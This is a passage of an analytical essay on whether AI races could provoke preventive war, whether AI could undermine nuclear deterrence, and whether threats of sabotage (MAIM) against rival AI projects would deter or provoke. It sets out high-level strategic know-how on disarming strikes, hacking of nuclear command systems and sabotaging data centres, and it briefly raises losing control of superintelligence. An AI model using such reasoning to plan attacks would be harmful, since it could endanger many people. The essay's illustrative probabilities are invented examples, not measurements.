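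The last three routes in the list don't require leaders to expect AI to be transformative. A government that thought AI was overrated could still face unemployed graduates, a malfunctioning weapon or persuasive bad advice. These routes could also make the others worse. For example, an AI adviser that exaggerated the chances of a successful strike would raise e in the formula above, even though the real chances hadn't changed.

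Burdette and his colleagues think none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight also help. This is a sensible reading of how states have behaved so far, but it is less reassuring if AI weakens some of those restraints. Leaders who rely on automated advice, for instance, may be worse at managing a crisis. Even if war is unlikely, uncertainty about AI's effect can raise the expected risk. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an online essay, suggests that someone who knew nothing more might think AI as likely to cut the yearly risk of nuclear war to a tenth as to multiply it by ten. The average of those two outcomes is about five times today's risk.

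### Does the case for racing also justify an attack?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) address Americans who want a crash programme to build superintelligence before China does. These Americans assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what China or Russia would then do if it saw the United States about to succeed.

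One argument starts with what a decisive military advantage would require. Military capability would have to improve suddenly, because other countries would keep pace with gradual improvement. Superintelligence would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities is not at the enemy's mercy. A nuclear rival would therefore see an American project that promised both as the end of its security. It would have reason to attack before the project was finished, since afterwards it could no longer deter anybody.

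They allow that a rival might not attack if it didn't realise how important superintelligence was, if the project stayed secret, or if it believed it could win the race itself. The first contradicts the assumption that governments understand what is at stake. They think the second is probably impossible for a project large enough to build superintelligence. The third requires a close race, which the United States could not be sure of winning either.

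An all-out attack would make no sense, because American nuclear retaliation would be as bad for the rival as American superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman expect a more limited attack, using cyberattacks, conventional strikes or possibly a few small nuclear weapons. If the rival thought it could end the American lead with such an attack and that neither side wanted a nuclear war, it might prefer the risk of escalation to certain defeat. They add that having a non-nuclear option could make an attack more likely, because the attacker would expect a milder response.

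Some American advocates have given rivals good reason to worry. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who hoped that democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) responds to Amodei's more recent writing by asking how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

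The argument works well against someone who is certain both that superintelligence will be decisive and that China will not intervene. It is weaker against a more cautious case for racing. Someone who sees only a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence will be decisive might still want to race as insurance, because racing costs money but brings commercial benefits whether or not superintelligence proves decisive. A Chinese government with the same estimate would have much less reason to attack, because an attack could start a war at once. A state can therefore justify racing with much less confidence that superintelligence will be decisive than it would need to justify an attack.

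The case for racing also doesn't require everyone to understand the stakes. The United States might race because it understood them, whether or not China did. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, predicts that China will follow American progress closely and says American laboratories probably couldn't prevent this. But it also reports that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. They could know exactly what an American laboratory was building and still doubt that it would work.

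If both governments think survival is at stake, the United States would see even a limited attack that destroyed its leading AI project as a threat to its survival, and might not respond with the restraint the attacker expected. An attacker that realised this would be slower to strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) nevertheless expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, and they hope this prospect will restrain everyone.

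Katzke and Futerman draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same assumptions. They think superintelligence presents countries with a trust dilemma rather than the better-known prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. In a trust dilemma, each side would most like both to hold back, and races only if it expects the other to race. They think countries would prefer mutual restraint because even the winner of a race to superintelligence would have had to risk a war, might lose control of the system, and might see its democracy give way to rule by whoever ran the project.

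Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 0. Holding back is the better choice only if the government thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. That requires a lot of trust between Washington and Beijing, so Katzke and Futerman propose a system for verifying that neither side is cheating. If the same government valued racing alone at 5, because it was sure it could control superintelligence and survive the attempt, it would race however much it trusted its rival. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also consider mutual restraint the rational choice for each state, but whether a particular government agrees depends on how it ranks these outcomes.

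### A slow approach or a fast one

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage disagree about whether faster AI progress makes war more likely. Kreps worries about a long "pre-AGI zone" in which states know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

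In her view, AGI itself could help governments understand each other. She imagines systems that could simulate how a blockade or sanctions would play out and warn leaders about consequences they had missed. Governments and companies would build their own systems but agree on common ways of testing them. If rivals then made similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other in a crisis.

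Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because fierce competition gives companies and countries a reason to cut corners, and AI is difficult to make safe even without that pressure. He points out that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors do. External testers, who might once have had many months with a new model, now often get days or weeks. As governments adopt the same technology for national security, carelessness will have more serious consequences. According to the collection's editors, he shares Mueller's worry that a state might attack out of fear for its nuclear deterrent.

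Kreps's and Brundage's arguments rest partly on different timelines. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Brundage, writing in the same year, expects computers to do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, unless somebody makes a serious effort to prevent it. The ambiguous period that worries Kreps is nearly over if Brundage is right, but would last decades if she is, giving the companies he criticises time to improve their habits and governments time to misjudge each other.

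Kreps and Brundage disagree about a question that depends on how much the yearly risk of war rises when AI progress is faster, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that. If an ambiguous period carries a 1 per cent risk of war each year, the total risk is about 18 per cent over twenty years and only 2 per cent over two, which favours Kreps. But if compressing the same progress into two years raised the yearly risk to 10 per cent, the total would be 19 per cent and haste would have no advantage. Burdette and Demelash's framework gives some support to Brundage, since they expect rapid change to make preventive attack more likely.

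Kreps's argument also assumes enough openness for the main governments to follow each other's progress. A faster race could easily reduce that openness. She acknowledges that a country that disclosed its progress might lose out to one that didn't, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. She hopes governments could proceed in small steps, for example by monitoring computing power and electricity use. Even then, clearer forecasts would prevent only the wars that arise from misunderstanding. An accurate simulation might show a government that its position was about to collapse and that an attack this year would probably succeed.

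Brundage regards poor security as normal in the AI industry. If spies can easily steal the best American models, China has less reason to fear being left behind and less reason to attack. But the United States could expect any monopoly to be short, which might make it more willing to use force to keep one. Better security would reassure the United States but alarm China. RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview with Frelinger and Mueller, suggests that some of the fear about AGI is self-induced.

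## Would nuclear weapons still deter?

A country that can still destroy its rival's cities has less to fear from falling behind in AI. The argument for a preventive war over AI is therefore much stronger if AI can take away a nuclear state's ability to retaliate, or if leaders believe it can.

A state has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to retaliate. The United States divides its weapons between missile silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed these approaches on the 80,000 Hours podcast after writing about AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025.

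### Wrestling matches and auctions

Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety from invasion depended on its armed forces, and so ultimately on its population and economy. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons broke this link because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea, for example, has less than half of South Korea's population and 2 per cent of China's, and Winter-Levy puts the combined economies of the United States and South Korea at about a thousand times the size of North Korea's. In an earlier century, a determined great power could have conquered such a country unless it had a strong ally. Now an invasion would be extremely dangerous, and American pressure has not even stopped North Korea from developing more weapons.

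On this argument, explosive growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. The rival might lose markets and influence, but it would keep whatever it was prepared to fight a nuclear war over, so it would have much less reason to start a preventive war.

Fearon compares great-power war before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the winner, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few nuclear weapons, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent.

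To illustrate the auction with invented numbers, suppose either side would lose 100 in a nuclear war. The weaker state would lose 40 by backing down, because its government would fall, while the stronger state would lose only 5. The highest risk of war each should accept is its loss from backing down divided by its loss from war, which is 40 per cent for the weaker state and 5 per cent for the stronger one. Doubling the stronger state's economy need not change either figure.

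But nuclear weapons don't prevent all wars. Fearon thinks the risk is highest when both sides care intensely about the same thing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did about Berlin and Cuba. An arsenal also gives weaker protection to territory that its owner doesn't consider vital. Better AI could bring a country large gains there, even if it couldn't dictate terms to a nuclear rival. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon expects AI to give similar advantages to whoever learns to use it first.

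### What AI would have to achieve

AI would free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation only if it enabled either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. This would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, and he doubts that even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success.

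If a rival has 200 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all of them is only about 13 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.97 per cent against each launcher. These figures assume that the attacks succeed or fail independently, but in practice one mistake in the targeting software could spare fifty launchers at once.

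Submarines are harder to find than missile-carrying trucks. Seawater blocks radar, low-frequency sound travels well but becomes distorted, and the area to search covers tens of millions of square miles. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, and direct underwater drones to follow them up. But one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could be disastrous for the attacker. Submarines can also use decoys that play recordings of their sounds. Fearon reports a suggestion that even if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could put them in Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't follow.

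Truck-mounted launchers are a more promising target, because finding them is largely a matter of spotting patterns in huge numbers of images. States already have more satellite and intercept data than human analysts can process. They also have pictures of launchers from military parades. Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bomb. But countermeasures can be cheap. Lalwani mentions netting over roads and decoy launchers, neither of which requires the defender to have equally good AI.

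In *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), the RAND researcher Edward Geist makes the stronger claim that the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike is computationally intractable. Sensor fusion combines incomplete and contradictory readings into one reliable picture, and the attacker would need it to find every weapon. Geist argues from theoretical computer science that the work grows so fast with the number of possibilities that no realistic computer could finish it. Decoys make the problem harder at little cost. Geist also argues that extra sensors can't remove uncertainty when an enemy is working to create it, a point reflected in the title of Lin's (2025) review, *More Data Is Not the Answer*. Geist's "fog-of-war machines", which Karadeniz (2025) discusses in another review, would use AI for deception as well as detection.

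Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go as far as Geist. Results about intractability usually concern a problem in general, but an attacker has to solve only one case, against a particular enemy who may have been careless. An approximate answer is also often much easier to compute than an exact one. It would be of little use to an attacker who has to find every submarine, but it could help one who would settle for destroying most of them.

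Missile defence has an even worse record. A defender has less than half an hour to track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys, and hit the right ones. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop a North Korean attack, but not a Russian one. AI could improve tracking and interceptor design. But it would need reliable data about decoys to recognise them, and rivals could disguise their missile tests to make that data misleading.

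Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon suggests that if criminals can smuggle large quantities of drugs into a country, a desperate state might smuggle in small nuclear weapons and hide them there. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles by itself, apparently partly because it feared that American missile defence would weaken its deterrent.

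An attacker might instead try to block the order to retaliate. AI-assisted hacking could blind early-warning systems or disrupt communications, and Winter-Levy regards this as the most plausible route and the hardest to assess. But the attacker couldn't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and the victim might interpret a discovered intrusion as the start of a nuclear attack. The American command system is made up of more than 150 smaller systems, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

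Fearon admits that he has no answer to some imaginable forms of AI, such as a system that could brainwash another country's leaders. No arrangement of submarines would help against that. But he doubts that nuclear war would be among the five worst problems in such a world. He adds that a government shouldn't want to race towards powers like these, because no one could build safeguards strong enough to make even its own leaders trustworthy with them.

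### Could a large lead in AI still break deterrence?

Many of the obstacles Fearon describes depend partly on cost, which AI could change. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. If a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side that wants to retaliate can always afford to keep up. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military equipment about tenfold by the mid-2030s. If only one side has that AI, the advantage could shift to the attacker.

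He imagines several huge projects under way at once. Radar satellites would look for the wakes of moving submarines, lasers would search the top 200 metres of the sea, and underwater drones would follow whatever they found. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down missiles that survived the first strike. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which he thinks might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. Leaders would then face weaker moral restraints on striking first, as well as weaker technical ones.

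In Pimpale's accounts of two rocket companies, research and development make up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. Even if AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by only about a half to two-thirds. For a tenfold reduction, the remaining costs, which include welding, materials and launches, would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale points out that some of this remainder is also white-collar work, and that some components cost far more than the materials in them. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can sell for over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

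The interceptor example requires a still larger change. A tenfold saving would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Pimpale's example of an attacker with a decisive advantage assumes a price of $100,000, a hundredfold saving. But price parity might be enough for a country whose economy AI had made several times larger than its rival's, since it could buy more interceptors than its rival could buy missiles. Economic size would then matter again to a nuclear power's safety, a link that Fearon says nuclear weapons broke. The attacker would still have to deal with cheap decoys, other methods of delivery and the need to coordinate everything.

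The rival would also see most of this coming, since filling an orbit with interceptors takes years and is visible to everyone. Winter-Levy is more concerned about software that suddenly gets better at interpreting intelligence a state already collects, because the rival might not know that anything had changed. The danger depends on whether AI improves faster than the threatened state can adapt. The Cold War offers a partial precedent. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people generally realise. Soviet boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, and Moscow was slow to respond. The United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal, but a technology that improved faster might give one side a larger advantage before its rival noticed.

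A first strike could matter even if it left the enemy with some weapons. Some strategists favour damage limitation, or destroying enough of an enemy's weapons to make a nuclear war less terrible for one's own side. Winter-Levy says this has long been US government policy, although most academics who study the subject are sceptical. Supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. If the enemy agrees, American threats to escalate become more believable.

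In the auction described above, the stronger state would accept only a 5 per cent risk because war would do it 100 units of damage. If AI reduced that damage to 10, the state would accept a 50 per cent risk and outbid the weaker state, even without a perfect first strike. Sceptics would reply that the damage wouldn't fall nearly that far. If 30 of an enemy's 300 warheads got through, the damage might still be 80, and the stronger state would accept a risk of only about 6 per cent. The disagreement is about how quickly damage rises with the number of nuclear explosions, which isn't a question about AI.

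Fearon accepts that AI might make first strikes somewhat more effective. But he expects the threatened state to respond by protecting its forces, and he thinks a leader is unlikely to attack deliberately because of a marginal improvement. The greater danger is a crisis or the early stage of a war, when each side fears that the other is about to strike and sees some advantage in going first. An attack then would be pre-emptive rather than preventive, but expectations about AI would have helped to cause it.

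Lalwani asks how a president would react if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would have to trust the system enough to launch hundreds of weapons on its advice. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what a nuclear war would look like, but have only a vague idea of life in a world where a rival had won the AI race.

### What if leaders merely fear for their deterrent?

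In his chapter in the same collection, Karl Mueller sees no clear reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes over AI than in other disputes, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. He cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling something similar if they were about to lose the race to AGI decisively. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that in a crisis, even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quicker to fire.

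Fearon could therefore be right about the technology and the danger could still remain. Most of his argument concerns an attacker's doubts, which may not reassure the other side. Suppose both governments think there is a 20 per cent chance that the stronger one could disarm the weaker. The stronger government wouldn't attack, because it would face an 80 per cent chance of retaliation. But the weaker government can't be sure of its rival's restraint, and may find a 20 per cent chance of being disarmed intolerable.

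Nuclear weapons therefore have two opposite effects on a government that expects a rival's AI to become decisive. The rival's arsenal makes a large attack close to suicidal, but the fear that its own arsenal will soon be useless gives the government a reason to launch the kind of limited attack that Katzke and Futerman expect. Mueller thinks the American and Chinese arsenals discourage each country from large attacks on the other's AI infrastructure, but there must be some threshold below which a small or deniable attack carries little risk of a nuclear reply. Nobody knows exactly where that threshold lies, and a frightened government could misjudge it.

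Such a government could also repair its deterrent instead of attacking. Decoys and better-protected communications would cost far less than a war, and the government wouldn't have to stop its rival's AI programme. How attractive repair is depends on timing. If the government expects the danger in ten years and can protect its forces in four, it should make the repairs and wait. If it expects the danger next year, repairs may look too slow, and sabotage might at least gain time.

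Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that anyone who hopes to dominate the world by winning the AGI race faces a dilemma. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner can't dictate to nuclear rivals, and if AGI threatens deterrence, those rivals will take dangerous steps to preserve it. A leader in the race might still escape the dilemma by moving too fast for anyone to respond. Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, thinks there is a great deal of hype about AI transforming deterrence, especially among people who work in AI. Even so, the hype itself has consequences if a general staff in Moscow or Beijing takes it seriously.

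### How nuclear states might respond

Pimpale expects nuclear states to change their behaviour before anyone finishes building the weapons he describes. The responses he and Winter-Levy discuss would all make retaliation more certain, but most would also create new risks.

| Response | How it preserves retaliation | New danger |
|---|---|---|
| More warheads and launchers | An attacker has more targets to find and destroy | An expensive arms race and greater hostility |
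| Faster-moving launchers and fewer radio signals | The enemy has less time and information to locate them | Accidents, and poorer communication in a crisis |
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before enemy warheads arrive | A false alarm could start a war |
| Delegated or automated launch | An attack on the leadership can't prevent retaliation | Unauthorised or mistaken use |

In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), Winter-Levy and Lalwani also warn that states worried about AI attacks on their command systems might require fewer steps to launch a counterattack. Fewer steps would leave less for an enemy to disrupt, but would also give the state's own officials fewer chances to notice a mistake.

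The states most likely to do this are probably those with the least confidence in their arsenals. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) tentatively argues that nuclear states confident in their second strike are less likely to integrate AI in ways that could make a crisis escalate at machine speed. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that were falling behind. If so, an American lead in AI could make Russian or Chinese nuclear forces more dangerous to the United States without reducing their ability to retaliate.

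Automation may also appeal to states that want to make nuclear threats, because a leader might hesitate to carry one out and a machine would not. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz discuss how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. The advantage would depend on the enemy knowing about the machine and believing that nobody could switch it off. If nobody could, errors would also be harder to correct.

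There is little evidence that governments have begun to respond in these ways. According to Pimpale, the United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028 and is pursuing interceptors in space as part of Golden Dome, its missile defence project. Both would worry a rival that feared for its deterrent. But American governments wanted missile defences long before they worried about AGI, and Poseidon shows that Russia was already looking for ways around them. An increase in either side's arsenal would be weak evidence of fear about AI, since each has several other reasons to expand.

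There is more evidence that AI is entering nuclear command systems. The Irregular Warfare Center analyzed three competing powers and concludes that each is quickly integrating AI into its nuclear infrastructure and that they haven't agreed on what meaningful human control requires in practice. It also reports criticism that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan doesn't explain how its policies apply to nuclear command. Rendall and colleagues note that several countries have promised to keep people in control of launch decisions, but doubt that every nuclear power would honor such promises. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that nuclear states have held no sustained talks on how to put them into practice.

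A government can use AI in its nuclear command system without letting it launch missiles. Software that sorts satellite images might give a president several more minutes to think, or show that an alarm was false. It could also lead officials to believe they can safely wait until the last moment, or rush them into a decision by presenting a mistaken warning as nearly certain. A government can't easily tell how a rival uses AI in its command system, so one that already feared for its deterrent would probably assume the worst.

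## Do threats against rival AI projects deter or provoke?

A government that fears for its nuclear deterrent may come to see a limited attack on its rival's AI project as the least bad choice. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argues that the prospect of such attacks could keep the peace. Under what the paper calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the effort. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower would have ruined itself by launching a nuclear attack.

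### Sabotage as a deterrent

If a state comes close to building superintelligence, its rivals may fear being dominated by that state or by a system it can't control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think these rivals could interfere, because a large AI project is relatively easy to sabotage. The options range from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres and their power supplies. A rival would presumably start with the milder methods, which it can deny and which are less likely to cause a war, and go further only if those failed.

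Each government can reason this way about the other. A government that expects sabotage can expect to gain less from racing to superintelligence, so it may hold back. This restraint would apply only to bids for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to keep strengthening their economies and armed forces with AI, and to keep the most dangerous systems away from rogue actors. They also claim that the leading AI powers are already in a state of MAIM, which would mean that nobody has to negotiate it.

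Some invented numbers show when a threat of sabotage would deter a project. Suppose the project costs 10, has a 60 per cent chance of success without interference, and would be worth 50 to its owner if it succeeded. The owner gains 20 on average. If rivals had an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project, the owner would lose 4 on average and would do better not to start. But if success were worth 500, the owner would still gain 50 on average at that level of risk, and rivals would need about a 97 per cent chance of stopping the project to deter the owner. This is a problem for MAIM, because a prize large enough to justify sabotage may also justify a project that will probably fail. The threat is stronger if the owner also fears a war.

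A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, when it can no longer save the state that was attacked, so a leader might not go through with it. A state that sabotages an AI project gains time, which it wants. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is mostly deterrence by denial, except that a state makes its rival's bid fail by attacking the project rather than by defending itself.

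Deterrence by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is less stable than nuclear deterrence. A state with a secure second strike can absorb an attack before deciding how to respond, but a saboteur has to act before the project succeeds, on a forecast that may be wrong. A large nuclear attack is also unmistakable, whereas a company training a dangerous system may look from outside much like one training a commercial product. Finally, leaders will go to great lengths to avoid even a small chance of losing their cities, but an ambitious government might accept a fair chance of losing six months' work.

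Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that the threat of sabotage will stop any great power from building superintelligence alone. They recommend making this standoff more stable because they think it is the safest path available. A reader could accept the prediction but find such a standoff horrifying, or like the idea but doubt that it will ever exist.

### One estimate of the odds

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, turns the prediction into a chain of three claims and gives a probability for each. He makes the United States the leader and China the saboteur, although he says the same logic would apply with the roles reversed. Russia may have more reason than China to attack, in his view, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. He estimates that:

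- There is a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to be almost wholly disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By this he means that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power.
- If China expects this, there is a 60 per cent chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months.
- If China does so, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

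Multiplied together, these give a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM will hold America back. The same figures imply chances for the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it but doesn't delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China delays American AI and the United States presses on | 17% |
| China delays American AI and the United States backs down | 25% |

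On these figures, sabotage leads to American restraint in three cases for every two in which the United States defies it. The Americans might defy it without going to war, by rebuilding somewhere safer, but China would then have to choose between giving up and attacking harder.

The 25 per cent may understate how well the threat would deter. Delaney points out that if Washington expected both an attack and its own retreat, its best choice might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. China would then have nothing to sabotage. A threat that worked perfectly would never cause a six-month delay, because China would not need to carry it out.

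Delaney describes the three claims as largely independent, but he also says that China is less likely to act if it expects a strong American response. His multiplication doesn't require independence, provided he estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier claims are true, which is hard to do. Suppose the United States is equally likely to yield or resist if attacked, and China has some idea which. If China acts 80 per cent of the time when the United States would yield and 40 per cent of the time when it would resist, it acts 60 per cent of the time overall, but the United States yields to two-thirds of the attacks. With Delaney's 70 per cent for the opening claim, the chance that MAIM works is 28 per cent. Overlooking the connection would mean using one-half instead of two-thirds, which gives 21 per cent.

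A connection like this matters less than the uncertainty in the estimates, which are one author's judgements about a situation that has never arisen. Raising all three by ten points would give a result of 39 per cent, and lowering them by ten points would give 15 per cent. The chain is more useful for locating a disagreement. Someone who thinks MAIM is hopeless may doubt that Chinese leaders take superintelligence seriously, or may think that they do but would never dare to attack, and different evidence would change each view.

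### Where is the line?

Hendrycks and Khoja have replied to critics of MAIM. Delaney sets out the objections and answers to many of them, drawing on that reply, on critics at RAND, IAPS and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and on his own thinking.

Critics object that an AI project has no definite point at which it becomes dangerous enough to attack. One possible threshold is AI systems starting to improve themselves, but that would happen gradually. The United States could add a little computing power each month, and no single increase would give China an obvious reason to act.

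Defenders answer that even a vague threat can deter. NATO has no fixed rule for when a member state will shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that none ever would. China could also show where its limits are by starting with small attacks and gradually escalating, which would give both governments time to negotiate.

The comparison with aircraft makes MAIM look somewhat better than it is. Incursions happen often and each has low stakes, so both sides can learn from experience what the other will tolerate. A race to superintelligence might happen only once. Secrecy also makes it hard to signal through small attacks. If engineers can't tell whether a failed training run was an accident or sabotage, the failure doesn't serve as a warning. China would have to let Washington know that it was responsible, and would then lose the deniability that made a small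 attack fairly safe.

A threat also has to seem serious. Delaney mentions that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action, so American officials might think a new one was a bluff. Small attacks could correct that mistake, but American officials could also read them as a sign that China was unwilling to do more.

### Could China see what was happening?

China can't sabotage a project it doesn't notice or understand. Even with good intelligence on American laboratories, it would need time to react. Delaney thinks AI would probably take months or years to go from automating research to transforming military power. That would be slow enough for China to react, but perhaps fast enough for the United States to gain a decisive advantage. China might not react in time if the change were much faster, and would have no reason to attack if it were slow enough for China to keep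 up. MAIM therefore depends on the technology developing at a moderate pace.

China could misjudge the situation in other ways. A breakthrough in algorithms could produce a jump that nobody outside the laboratory expected, although Delaney says this would be surprising given how steady progress has been. Chinese researchers sceptical of language models might work on other designs and discover too late that the American approach had succeeded. Even with perfect knowledge of an American model, China wouldn't know how the model would affect the balance of power.

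An attacker also needs to know whether its sabotage worked. If it overestimates the damage, it may stop too early and lose the race, and if it underestimates the damage, it may attack again unnecessarily. The victim has an incentive to mislead the attacker, either by hiding its losses to look unbeatable or by exaggerating them to avoid another attack.

### Hardening, and the pressure to attack early

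The United States could respond to sabotage by moving its AI work underground or spreading it across many sites. Defenders of MAIM reply that AI computing is currently very centralised and that protecting it would cost a lot of money and take a long time, during which China might catch up. China might also corrupt an American model, or merely claim to have. If American generals no longer trusted the model, they couldn't use it to gain a decisive military advantage, even if its computers still worked.

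Distance already gives the leading AI powers some protection. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, expects most American and Chinese data centres to stay within their own countries' borders, safe from all but the most aggressive attacks. But if a large share of the economy came to depend on a few dozen enormous sites, defence planners would have to protect them against sabotage, cyberattack and conventional strikes.

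Better protection may make an attack less likely to succeed, but it may also lead a rival to attack sooner, because waiting for better information is worthwhile only if a later attack would still work. Suppose a government sees a 30 per cent chance that a rival's project will cause it a loss of 20, and attacking would itself cause it a loss of 2. An attack now has a 60 per cent chance of preventing the larger loss, so it is worth 1.6 on average. If the rival will have protected its sites within a year, cutting the attack's chance of success to 20 per cent, waiting to learn whether the danger is real is worth only 0.6, so the government does better to attack now.

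If the rival had finished protecting its sites before anyone was frightened, the government would have had no reason to attack, because an attack with a 20 per cent chance of success would have lost it 0.8 on average. The danger is therefore greatest while the rival is building the protection, especially if construction begins in a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its whole AI ecosystem more resilient, partly to deter conflict. Their proposal looks safer if the work starts early and proceeds steadily.

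Threats of sabotage can themselves create pressure to attack early. A threatened state has good reason to protect its project, conceal it or finish it faster, and perhaps to disable the rival's means of attack. Each of these steps gives the rival less time to act. Even if the rival made the threat only to slow the race, it must now decide whether to carry out the threat before losing the chance.

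The main answer to this problem is for each side to have a way to check that the other isn't cheating. Delaney says that a cooperative standoff could last with sound verification, but that without it each side would be under pressure to break out first. This makes MAIM look more like a way to enforce an agreement than a substitute for one. One reason to rely on threats in the first place is that verification isn't available, but in that case the standoff is much less likely to survive for the years or decades that careful development might take.

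### Would the other side back down?

Chinese leaders might decide that sabotage is too likely to start a war. No two nuclear powers have fought a major war against each other, and the United States could promise severe retaliation in advance. AI is also closely tied to the economy and the armed forces, so Washington might see an attack on a data centre as broader than China intended. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues that data infrastructure will connect the Pentagon's missiles, aircraft, space systems and drones (Fortune, 2026). An American commander who agreed might see an attack on a large data centre as the start of an attack on US forces, even if China only wanted to delay a research project.

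The main reason to expect America to back down is that Americans would gain little by fighting on. Delaney thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. A settlement in which both countries survived as great powers would meet most American objectives. But American leaders might see backing down as weakness, and those who favoured confrontation might win the argument. A president could make retreat easier by saying that the United States was slowing down because of its own worries about safety.

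The outcome would depend largely on what China did with its own AI. If it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead itself, the United States would have strong reason to fight back, because stopping would mean losing the race to China. Delaney expects that a China frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own work if the United States slowed down. China could then offer those limits in exchange for American restraint. A threat is much more likely to work if the other side believes that complying will end the danger.

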